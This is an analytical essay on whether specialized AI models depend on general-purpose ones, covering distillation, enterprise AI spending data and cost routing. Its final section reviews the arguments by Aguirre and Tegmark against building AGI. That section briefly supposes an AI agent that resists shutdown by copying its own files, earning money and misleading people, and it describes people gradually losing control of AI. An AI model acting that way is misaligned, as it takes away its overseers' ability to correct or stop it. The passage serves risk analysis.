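*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that agents mostly do routine tasks. An agent that books travel may call a language model dozens of times, to pull a date out of an email, fill in a form, or choose which tool to use next. Most of these calls are repetitive and need an answer in a fixed format. The paper says that small models (in 2025, those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters) can handle such calls, and that developers should use a large model only when they need one.

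The main attraction of small models is efficiency. The paper estimates that a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters has 10 to 30 times the delay, energy use and computation of one with 7 billion. It also describes how to replace an agent's large model with small ones. Developers record the agent's calls to the large model, remove private data, and group similar calls together. They then fine-tune a small model on each group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. They may also distill the large model's answers into the small one. This method depends on the large model doing the job first, because its calls supply the training examples.

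"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of model calls that small models could take over in three existing agents. The estimates are 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They are judgments based on what the agents do, and the paper did not test them by replacing the models and measuring the results.

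Even if the estimates are right, they imply a much smaller saving than the headline figure. If every call originally cost the same and small models took over 60% of them at a twentieth of the price, the total bill would fall to 0.4 + 0.6/20, or 43% of what it was. Across the three agents, with small models 10 to 30 times cheaper per call, the whole agent would become between 1.6 and 3.1 times cheaper. The calls left for the large model are probably also the longest, which would reduce the saving further.

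A small model is also cheap only if it gets enough requests to keep its chip busy. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and can handle 10,000 requests an hour with a small model, or 0.02 cents each, while the provider of a large model charges 20 times as much, or 0.4 cents. A company with only 100 requests an hour would still pay for the whole chip to run its own small model. That comes to 2 cents per request, five times the price of the large model, and the company would need 500 requests an hour to break even. Companies that serve one large model to thousands of customers can keep their chips busy much more easily. The paper accepts this objection as valid and says "the jury is still out," though it expects better software to reduce the problem.

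Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. The paper cites Nvidia's small models and software as evidence, and companies that run small models themselves need chips. But Nvidia also sells the chips for large models, so it isn't obvious which outcome would earn it more. The researchers say the views are their own.

Large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token have slightly weakened the cost argument for small models. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 150 times smaller, but it still needs about a fifth as much computation per token.

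### A model for Excel

Microsoft put the idea into practice in 2026 with MAI-Code-1-Flash, a specialized model for its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model solved 51.2% of the problems in a difficult programming test, compared with 35.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

DataNorth's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives the size of MAI-Code-1-Flash as 5 billion parameters, but this is probably the number it uses for each token. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 138 billion parameters for the version released in August, with 5 billion active at a time. The model is quick and cheap to run, but it wouldn't fit on a phone.

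Microsoft then trained the first version further by having it practice spreadsheet tasks in an Excel environment. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that the resulting model performs about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks and can run on older chips. He adds that Microsoft's new models have in many cases cut chip costs by 50% to 90% in the products that use them.

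The comparison covers only the most common tasks, where a specialist ought to do well. Microsoft's system for finding security flaws uses a specialized model for up to 90% of tasks and leaves the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. Those hardest tasks may well account for more than 10% of the total value, since one serious flaw can cost a company more than a hundred trivial ones.

Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash depends on general-purpose AI, although Microsoft emphasizes that it trained the model "without distillation from third-party models." Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists MAI-Thinking-1, the company's own general reasoning model, as a dependency. The training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens and includes books and ordinary web pages as well as code. Microsoft chose it partly to preserve the broad abilities of MAI-Thinking-1. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 also helped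 label the data and wrote descriptions of code. Microsoft has become less dependent on other companies' general-purpose models by building its own.

### A model for programmers

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, instead started with another company's model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, after comparing several candidates. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks many times and the training program strengthened whatever had led to good solutions. The tasks ran in copies of Cursor's software so that the model practiced in the same conditions it would work in.

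Composer 2 was about as good at programming as the best models of early 2026, and cheaper to run. It is specialized but large, with more than a trillion parameters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi model and came third in an independent ranking of coding agents.

Cursor found that reinforcement learning improved Composer 2's best attempts out of many along with its average attempt. This suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve problems that Kimi K2.5, the model it came from, would probably not have solved. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to pick solutions it could already find more reliably. If so, its best attempts shouldn't improve much with training.

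Moonshot gets something in return for supplying the base model. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under "an authorized commercial partnership." Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that other prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

In June 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026) that the two companies had trained a model from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and is general-purpose, not limited to programming. It was probably Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes as the first model that SpaceX's AI business trained with Cursor. So one of the most successful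 makers of specialized models helped to build a general one once it had access to enough chips. This doesn't prove that Cursor needed a broader model for its programmers, because SpaceX sells Grok as a general chatbot and had its own reasons to want one.

### Who pays for the general model

These cases support the argument that specialized models depend on general ones. If the best specialized models are derived from general-purpose models, someone has to build and pay for the general model before the specialized ones can create any value. A country can't have Composer and Harvey's legal model without first having had a general model like Kimi.

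Suppose a general-purpose model costs $500 million to build, and 100 companies turn it into specialists. Each specialist is worth $20 million more than it costs to make and run, so together they create $2 billion of value. None of them would exist without the general model, and none of the companies could have paid for it alone. It makes little sense to ask how much of the $2 billion comes from specialization, because the value depends on both the general model and the specialization.

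Busbridge and colleagues similarly found that a developer who wants only one student and has no teacher should skip distillation and train the student directly. Distillation saves money when a teacher already exists or will have other uses. Suppose a teacher costs $50 million, a directly trained student $3 million and a distilled one $1 million. Each distilled student saves $2 million, so the teacher pays for itself only if the developer trains more than 25 students.

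Developers rarely have to do this calculation, because people who pay to use the teacher as a general-purpose model have already covered much of its cost. If nobody were allowed to sell general-purpose models, revenue from the specialized models would have to cover all of it.

But the same results weaken the dependence argument. Since ordinary training can match distillation given enough data and computing power, a large teacher saves money but isn't strictly required. Developers could train a small model directly on broad data and then fine-tune it. Broad training is still needed, because the small model would still be general-purpose, but this suggests that useful specialized models might not need a model close to the frontier.

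### The dispute over Chinese models

Whether followers need a frontier model is also part of a dispute between the United States and China. In September 2026, American authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the accusation covered six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, some specialized American models are derived from a Chinese model that was trained partly on the outputs of American ones.

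Distillation is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. According to AsiaOne, American officials told Chinese regulators in July that some practices of Chinese developers could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a way to measure its contribution.

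The evidence shows more clearly that distillation is widespread than how much it contributes. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and other records. In one example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in other languages for small Qwen models. In another, researchers from the food delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate programming agents. In both cases, distillation added particular skills to models that already had broad training, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that distillation can replace building a general-purpose model. But published company documents may not include the most aggressive cases, so the official could still be right about the frontier.

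If distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress, that progress would slow if American laboratories stopped building stronger models, and companies like Cursor and Harvey would get better open-weight models more slowly. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese laboratories would continue without much trouble.

Distillation also makes it harder for the builder of a general-purpose model to recover its costs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 difficult answers at $1 each and uses them to train a student that then answers ten million similar questions. The teacher's owner receives $5,000, however much those ten million answers are worth. This is good for users in the short run, but if teachers' owners capture too little of the value, fewer companies will want to pay for the next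 teacher. Partnerships like Moonshot's with Cursor are one way around the problem, and owning both models, as Microsoft does, is another.

### Using an old teacher for years

One reply to the dependence argument is that the world already has plenty of general-purpose models. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and its parameters don't wear out. Developers could keep making specialized models from it for years, even if nobody trained a larger one. The money used to build it has also already been spent, so that expense isn't a reason to build another.

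Cursor made two generations of Composer from the same base model, and its reinforcement learning results suggest that a specialist can learn to do things its base could not. Busbridge and colleagues found that a weaker teacher model is sometimes better for a very small student model. Fine-tuning or a search tool can supply new facts. A bookkeeping model made from a 2026 teacher could still read invoices in 2036, as long as somebody kept it up to date with the tax rules.

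The reply is weaker for tasks that current models can't do. The leading model fully passed only 27% of the tasks in one version of Harvey's legal test, so for most of them it has no good answer for a student model to copy. Reinforcement learning can help where somebody can score the attempts, but the base model has to succeed at least occasionally, because training has nothing to strengthen if the model never produces an acceptable report. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may have to wait for breakthroughs by whoever builds the teacher models.

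The reply is therefore stronger for a world that stopped building better general-purpose models than for a free market. In such a world, an old teacher might support a great deal of useful work, and its specialists would face no newer competitors. In a free market, old teachers will probably matter much less, because a company that sticks with a 2026 base model will be competing with companies that have something better.

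### Systems that need no general teacher

Some narrow systems don't descend from general-purpose models at all. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures, and GraphCast from weather records. Michaud and colleagues open their paper by saying that the most competent AI systems in any domain are general ones, which is too strong for protein structure prediction or weather forecasting. Later they say, more carefully, that in many domains developers can train good specialists on data from that domain alone. Their example is self-driving cars, although Waymo used Gemini to prepare its cars for rare scenes.

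Distillation doesn't require a general teacher. In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a group of ten speech recognition models that only matched sounds to speech. The group correctly identified 61.1% of short pieces of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained in the usual way. A student the same size as that single model reached 60.8%, which is most of the improvement. All of the models were narrow, and they were trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded English.

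The dependence argument is therefore weak where a domain has plenty of its own data and the task needs few skills from outside it. But much office work needs knowledge from outside its domain. A dispute over a supply contract may depend on how long frozen fish keeps, or on whether a port was closed for a holiday. A model trained only on contracts would contain too little information about fish and holidays to be much help, and so far the practical way to supply it has been to start with a model trained on data about nearly every subject.

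## What companies pay for

A company that reviews supply contracts may need a model with broad knowledge, but not always the most capable one. Spending records from 2026 show how much companies pay for the most capable models anyway. The two most detailed sets come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic.

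### Ramp's payment records

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes card and bill payment data from more than 70,000 American businesses. Payment records are better evidence than surveys because nobody has to remember or guess what they spent. But Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and its token counts come only from customers that use its software for tracking AI costs, a group with an even larger share of technology firms. Ramp sells this software, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills.

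*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the top models, Opus and Fable from Anthropic and Sol and Astra from OpenAI, received 69.5% of spending in October. Their share of use was much smaller. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), frontier models accounted for 45% of tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August.

Among Ramp's customers, 1% of firms supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in the top 1% by spending per employee spends $10,200 per employee a month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. The heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering departments account for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

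So Ramp's totals mainly reflect software developers using AI to write code. If every hospital and construction company on Ramp switched to a narrow system, the totals would hardly change.

### Menlo's estimates

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimates that companies' yearly spending on using generative AI reached $177 billion by September, up from $33 billion in 2025. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, received 69% of it, up from 50% the year before. Open-weight models accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

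Menlo gains if people believe that Anthropic and its closest rivals are winning, and these figures suggest that they are. But other evidence points the same way. YipitData's *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (2026) examined about $3 billion of spending on Amazon's and Google's cloud services by nearly 3,000 small and mid-sized customers, and found that open-weight models received next to nothing. YipitData, which sells such data to investors, had expected cost-conscious firms like these to switch first. (A firm that rents chips and runs Kimi on them may look like an ordinary cloud customer in this kind of data, so the true amount is probably somewhat higher.)

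Ramp's 69.5% is the share going to frontier models, while Menlo's 69% is the share going to frontier labs. If a company pays OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheapest models, that spending raises Menlo's figure and lowers Ramp's. A third figure close to 69% measures something nearly opposite. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter, counting only the models it could identify as open or closed.

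| Source | Share | Of what | Who or what has that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian | 69.5% | Ramp customers' spending on models | Four top model families |
| Menlo Ventures | 69% | All business spending on using generative AI, including apps | The companies that build frontier models |
| *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* | 69.1% | Tokens on one marketplace | Open-weight models |

### The prices behind the shares

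A model's share of spending and its share of tokens together imply a relative price. If top models have a share s of spending and a share t of tokens, each of their tokens costs

[s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)]

times as much as other models' tokens. The shares have to come from the same period and the same group of models. It would be a mistake to combine October's 69.5% of spending with September's 45% of tokens, which gives a ratio of 2.8. September's share of spending was 67.7%, which gives

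(0.677 / 0.323) / (0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 2.6

Ramp reported an average price of 68 cents per million tokens in early September. At that average, the top models would cost about $1.02 per million tokens and the rest about 40 cents.

The two shares still aren't fully comparable. The token share is for early September, while the spending share is for the whole month, during which OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. Ramp's later list of top models also includes Astra, which isn't named in the earlier one. So the true ratio could easily be 2 or 3.

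Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives comparable token and spending shares for individual models in the summer. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent, so it cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its dollars, so it cost about 10% less per token than the average of OpenAI's other models. A company that avoids the best model to save money should therefore check that it costs more.

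Menlo's shares of spending and usage imply that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per token as open-weight ones. But the spending and usage figures may not cover the same models. In its previous report, Menlo Ventures (2025) left out payments to companies such as Fireworks AI that run models for others, and many businesses get their open-weight models from such companies. If the new report does the same, it counts some open-weight usage but not the spending on it, and the true price gap is smaller.

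### Why spending undercounts cheap models

Suppose a retailer pays $1,000 a month for a cheap model that sorts its customers' emails and $1,000 a month for a frontier model that helps write its software. If the cheap model's price falls by 80%, as Luna's did in 2026, the retailer pays $200 for the same sorting, and the frontier model's share of its bill rises from 50% to 83%. The sorting is still worth as much to the retailer as before.

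Falling prices could partly explain why the top models' share of spending on Ramp rose slightly in October. The average price of a token fell by 21% in about a month, and if cheap models' prices fell fastest, their share of spending could shrink even while they did more work.

The September shares show how large the effect might be. If tokens from cheap and top models were equally valuable on average, cheap models would have produced 55% of the value for 32% of the money. Their share of the value would be as low as 32% only if the top models' tokens were worth 2.6 times as much on average. That is possible, since companies presumably send their most important work to the best models. But companies also use expensive models for trivial work. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees' token use after people raised their rank by giving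 AI throwaway tasks.

A similar gap could last for years. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth trillions of dollars, but open models to earn more in total, spread over many more companies. If this forecast is right, anyone who judges the value of cheap models by the revenue of the largest AI companies will miss most of it.

### Trading down

Business customers became much more careful about costs during 2026. Uber limited employees' use of AI after spending its yearly budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that companies were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Many chose OpenAI's Terra or Anthropic's Sonnet, which are a step below the top models.

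The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, because AI companies cut prices and customers moved to cheaper models. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) describes further cuts on September 22. OpenAI said its new Sol and Luna models would halve costs for its largest business customers, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

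Cheaper tokens have not yet reduced total spending. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. With prices down by 21%, that implies they bought roughly 28% more tokens, though the price and spending figures don't cover exactly the same period. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

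Customer support's share of spending by department also rose, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks that companies are probably using models in customer service chatbots, and that this work suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones. Spending is concentrated, so a few big customers may explain much of a jump this large. Still, answering questions about late parcels is repetitive work that suits a specialized model, as Decagon's customer-service models suggest.

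Most of this movement is from one general-purpose model to another. The savings therefore show that companies often don't need the most capable model, but they don't show that companies can do without a general-purpose model.

### Calling the expensive model when necessary

A company can also use a cheap model for most tasks and pay for a frontier model only for tasks that are too hard for it. Harvey did this in July, according to *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a Wall Street Journal report. Harvey gave everyday legal tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. GLM-5.2 used a tool to judge whether a task was too difficult and, if it was, called Anthropic's Fable 5 to take over.

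Suppose the cheap model costs 10 cents per task, the frontier model costs $1, and 15% of tasks need the frontier model. The average cost is then

$0.10 + 0.15 × $1 = $0.25

which is a quarter of what the frontier model would cost for everything. With these prices, routing saves money as long as fewer than 90% of tasks need the expensive model. The frontier model gets 60% of the money for finishing 15% of the tasks, which is another reason why shares of spending make cheap models look less useful than they are.

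The saving depends on how reliably the cheap model identifies tasks it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it gives confident wrong answers on 2% of tasks that the frontier model would have got right, and each error costs the company $50. Those errors cost an average of $1 per task, more than the 75 cents that routing saves. At a law firm, a missed clause in a contract can cost far more than $50.

锦缎 also describes a test in which Cursor built a web browser from scratch. It cost slightly more than $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with Cursor's own Composer model working alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This is a single test by a company that sells Composer, and the commentary doesn't compare the quality of the two browsers. But a difference this large suggests that a specialized model can do much of the work on a big project if a frontier model is available for the hardest parts.

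Large companies seem to prefer using existing models to training their own. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed senior executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. The three work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and they did not choose the companies at random. Of the companies surveyed, 81% were using or testing three or more model families. Companies had also moved away from fine-tuning, toward writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models. Startups, however, often still fine-tune open-weight models.

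This is evidence against the prediction that most businesses will train their own specialized models. A bank can get a tool for one job by writing careful instructions for a general-purpose model, without training anything, and it can replace the model next month. Zoom, the video-meeting company, has done some of both. It saved a lot of money by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama, and it now also uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

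### Why buyers pass over cheaper open models

Many companies pay for expensive models even when a cheaper one seems just as good. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using data from OpenRouter, which then handled slightly less than 1% of the market for running language models.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and more than 95% of its revenue. On average, they cost about six times as much as open models, but Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' scores on standard tests when they came out and usually caught up within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

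Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where a customer used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. They calculated that switching would have saved these customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, this suggests that businesses could have saved about $24.8 billion in a year. With other estimates of the market's size, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

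Businesses probably weren't wasting the full $24.8 billion. The calculation compares two models only on price and test scores. But a company that has spent months writing instructions for one model may have to redo that work for another, and the estimate doesn't subtract this cost. Some companies also have legal or security reasons to avoid a Chinese supplier. Nagle and Yue say that customers may have good reasons for their choices, and that their data can't separate these reasons from habit or brand loyalty.

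According to Nagle, some of the reasons companies give for avoiding open models are mistaken. One is the fear that using an open model will make private data public, even though a company can run such a model on its own servers. Yet the executives in Wang and colleagues' survey gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models. They also mentioned how fast closed models improve and how few AI experts their companies employ.

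The shortage of experts may explain much of why companies don't switch to open models, because many spend too little on AI for switching to be worthwhile. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the median business that paid for AI spent $10.59 per employee in June. For a company with 100 employees, that is about $12,700 a year. If open models cut the bill by 70%, the company would save about $8,900 a year, much less than the cost of employing an engineer to maintain the models.

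Businesses that used model-serving platforms, through which companies get most open and Chinese models, spent a median of $248 per employee a month. At that rate, the same 70% saving would come to more than $200,000 a year for a business with 100 employees. Only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used these platforms in June. Most of them were heavy users of AI, who have more to save, and 96.4% also bought from OpenAI or Anthropic. They apparently used cheap models to do more with AI while keeping the expensive ones.

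On OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue's split between closed and open models has reversed. Open-weight models produced about 20% of its tokens in 2025 and 69.1% in the later snapshot. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line or two of code, so if the same people stayed on the site, the reversal suggests that many had been using closed models out of habit. But cost-conscious developers may also have joined OpenRouter because it offers cheap models, and judging by Menlo's 19%, businesses in general have changed much less.

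Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their study, so its results don't measure how well specialized models compete. Switching from closed to open models would have reduced spending but left the economy just as dependent on general-purpose AI.

### A model that can't write

Jev, which a startup called TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, is probably the closest product in this market to narrow AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *TypeSafe Jev* that Jev can't write at all. A program sends it some data and a question, and Jev returns a choice from a list of up to 255 options, a score, or the probability that something is true.

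AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) gives an example from customer support. Jev reads a customer's message and estimates the probability that the customer is asking for a refund. Ordinary software then checks whether the customer is eligible and how much the company may pay. Because Jev can't make promises, it can't promise a refund that breaks the rules, but it can still misread the message.

TypeSafe trains Jev to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration helps a company decide when to involve a person. Suppose a wrong decision costs $20 and having an employee decide costs $1. The company should let the software act alone whenever the chance of a mistake is below 1/20, or 5%. It can't apply this rule with a model that is right 95% of the time overall but gives no reliable indication of which answers are doubtful.

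Jev charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. That is about a sixteenth of the average price per million tokens that businesses on Ramp were paying in early September. TypeSafe says Jev answers in under about half a second, while frontier models take at least three seconds on similar questions.

Vercel, which sells developers access to many models, reported in *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* that 13% of its paying teams used Jev in its first 24 hours, more than twice the first-day share of any other recent model. But trying a model costs almost nothing, especially at Jev's prices, so first-day use reflects curiosity more than lasting demand.

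Better evidence comes from Jack & Jill, a company that matches people with jobs. For each open role, it has Jev score 6,000 candidates and sends the best 2,000 to a second model for closer review. It used to do the first step with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap general-purpose model. In a test on 150 roles, Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's included 93.9%. The difference was not statistically significant. The cost fell from about 76 cents to 9 cents per 1,000 candidates.

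Jev costs 54 cents to assess the 6,000 candidates for a role, and Gemini could do the same job for $4.56. Jev is 88% cheaper, but it saves only about $4 per role because Gemini was already so cheap. Jev's share of the work is far larger than its share of any AI budget. A recruiter who spent one minute on each candidate would need 100 hours, but companies could avoid most of that expense without Jev by using Gemini. When a cheap general-purpose model is available, even a very good specialized model may add little value.

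Jev also isn't quite a narrow system as this dispute uses the term, because it can judge both refund requests and job candidates. Its subjects aren't restricted, but what it can do with its answers is. A society that wanted to avoid general AI would have to decide which of these two kinds of limit it cared about. TypeSafe trains Jev on synthetic data that it generates itself.

### What the records leave out

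These records mostly leave out spending on narrow AI, so they can't measure it. Menlo counts only generative AI, and its 2025 figures exclude AI features inside existing software. Ramp mainly tracks the large model developers, companies that run models for others, and some specialized AI vendors. If a bank builds its own fraud detector, neither Menlo nor Ramp would count what it spends on salaries and servers as AI spending.

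The amounts left out may be very large. Google's and Meta's ad-ranking models, for example, help bring in more than $500 billion a year in revenue, almost three times Menlo's estimate for all business spending on generative AI. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) compares four estimates of the AI market in 2025. The largest, Gartner's $1.478 trillion, is 40 times the smallest, Menlo's $37 billion, because each estimate covers a different set of products. (Menlo's new report gives $33 billion for 2025, apparently because it now counts differently.) A share of "AI spending" therefore means little without a definition of what counts as AI.

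In programming, narrow and general approaches compete directly for customers. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI for writing software. About 70% of this, $24 billion, goes to AI labs that built general-purpose models and then adapted them for programmers, up from $1 billion a year earlier. The labs lead even though programming has the data, clear tests and volume that favor narrow systems, and so ought to suit specialists as well as any office work does. The other companies' sales grew to 2.9 times what they had been, so specialists are also gaining customers, but more slowly.

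Businesses also seem to be buying generality more than autonomy. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, notes that agents working around the clock would use tokens at weekends. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of it. In Ramp's data, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work.

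Menlo, on the other hand, reports that agents now use 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The two findings are compatible if employees give agents tasks on a weekday morning and check the results that afternoon. An agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching, so the weekly pattern doesn't show how closely people supervise agents. But the pattern does suggest that few businesses have handed whole operations over to AI.

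### Spending and profit

Spending on AI shows what companies hope to gain, and many can't yet identify a gain. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. If most of the spending had already returned several times its cost, more companies would presumably have reported an effect.

The other 63% may still have benefited. A company may pass its savings on to customers because its competitors have the same tools, or its staff may do better work that nobody measures. Consumers also get more value from chatbots than they pay for, and the difference never appears in a company's accounts.

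The benefits may also depend on a company's age. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports on JPMorganChase Institute data from 124,000 small businesses. Regular users of AI made that much more in the first year, but businesses at least eight years old saw no gain. Owners who take up AI early may be more ambitious anyway, so AI may not have caused all the difference. But the contrast between young and old firms fits the experiment in which startups earned more after seeing how others had reorganized their work around AI. A new business can design its jobs around what a model does well instead of fitting the model into existing jobs, as an old one usually has to.

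## Whether avoiding generality would avoid the danger

People who would give up the most general AI mostly accept that companies want to buy it, but they think it is too dangerous to build for now and that safer kinds of AI could supply most of what people want. Two physicists have argued this in detail. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) traces the worst danger to a combination of three properties in one system. Max Tegmark told a conference in November 2024 that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024).

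### Three properties in one system

Aguirre's three properties are autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He worries most about loss of control, in which AI does things that people don't want and can't stop. He asks the reader to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than you. You would soon be approving plans you didn't understand, and if you insisted on understanding them, your competitors would overtake you. So people might lose control gradually by accepting good advice, without any machine seizing it.

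An AI agent that tried to keep itself running against its owner's wishes would have to act without permission. It would also need several unrelated skills, such as copying its own files, earning money and misleading people, and it would have to use them better than the people trying to stop it. A self-driving car acts without permission, but it can't mislead people. A highly capable model that only answers questions can produce a harmful plan, but somebody has to carry it out. A general assistant with weak skills may well do something foolish, but its owner will probably notice and switch it off.

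Narrow systems are also easier to test. Aguirre points out that although nobody can predict a chess program's moves, everyone knows it will only play chess. It is hard to predict even what kinds of things a general-purpose model will do.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) wants AGI developers to give numerical guarantees, as jet engine makers do. He puts the permitted failure rate for an engine at less than 0.0001% per hour, or one failure in a million hours. If a system runs for n hours of tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that an engine meets the limit by testing alone would therefore take 3 million hours without a failure, which a thousand engines could complete in 125 days.

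Testing only works if the tests resemble normal use. Flights are much like one another, and so are mammograms, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything people will ask a general agent to do. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually guarantee some properties, for example that a person can always switch the system off, though he calls this a very ambitious program.

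He also admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. Autonomy is especially easy to add, since developers can turn a chatbot into an agent with software that lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. A very capable general adviser is therefore close to having the dangerous combination. AlphaFold is far from having it, since no amount of extra software would enable it to write a persuasive email. A lack of generality therefore probably gives more durable protection than a lack of either of the other two properties.

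### What people would keep

Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals." This is broader than the usual meaning, because it includes self-driving cars, which act on their own. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, goes further and accepts general-purpose models of roughly human ability, as long as people stay in control of them. So neither Tegmark nor Aguirre proposes an economy with only narrow systems.

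A ban on generality would sacrifice some of the benefits Tegmark expects from tool AI, which include new medicines, safer roads, cleaner energy and education tailored to each pupil. Narrow systems are already helping with medicines and road safety. But a tutor that can explain both fractions and the French Revolution is a general-purpose model, so the ban would rule it out.

Aguirre thinks the world might lose "surprisingly little" without AGI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Webb's claim, if correct, is a good reason to think the world could stop at a certain level of general AI, but it doesn't support the idea that narrow systems would have been enough.

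Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He replies that people can still build AGI later if they wait, but may not be able to recover if they build it too early. This argument is strong for someone who thinks the risk is large, but less persuasive to a patient who will die before a cure arrives.

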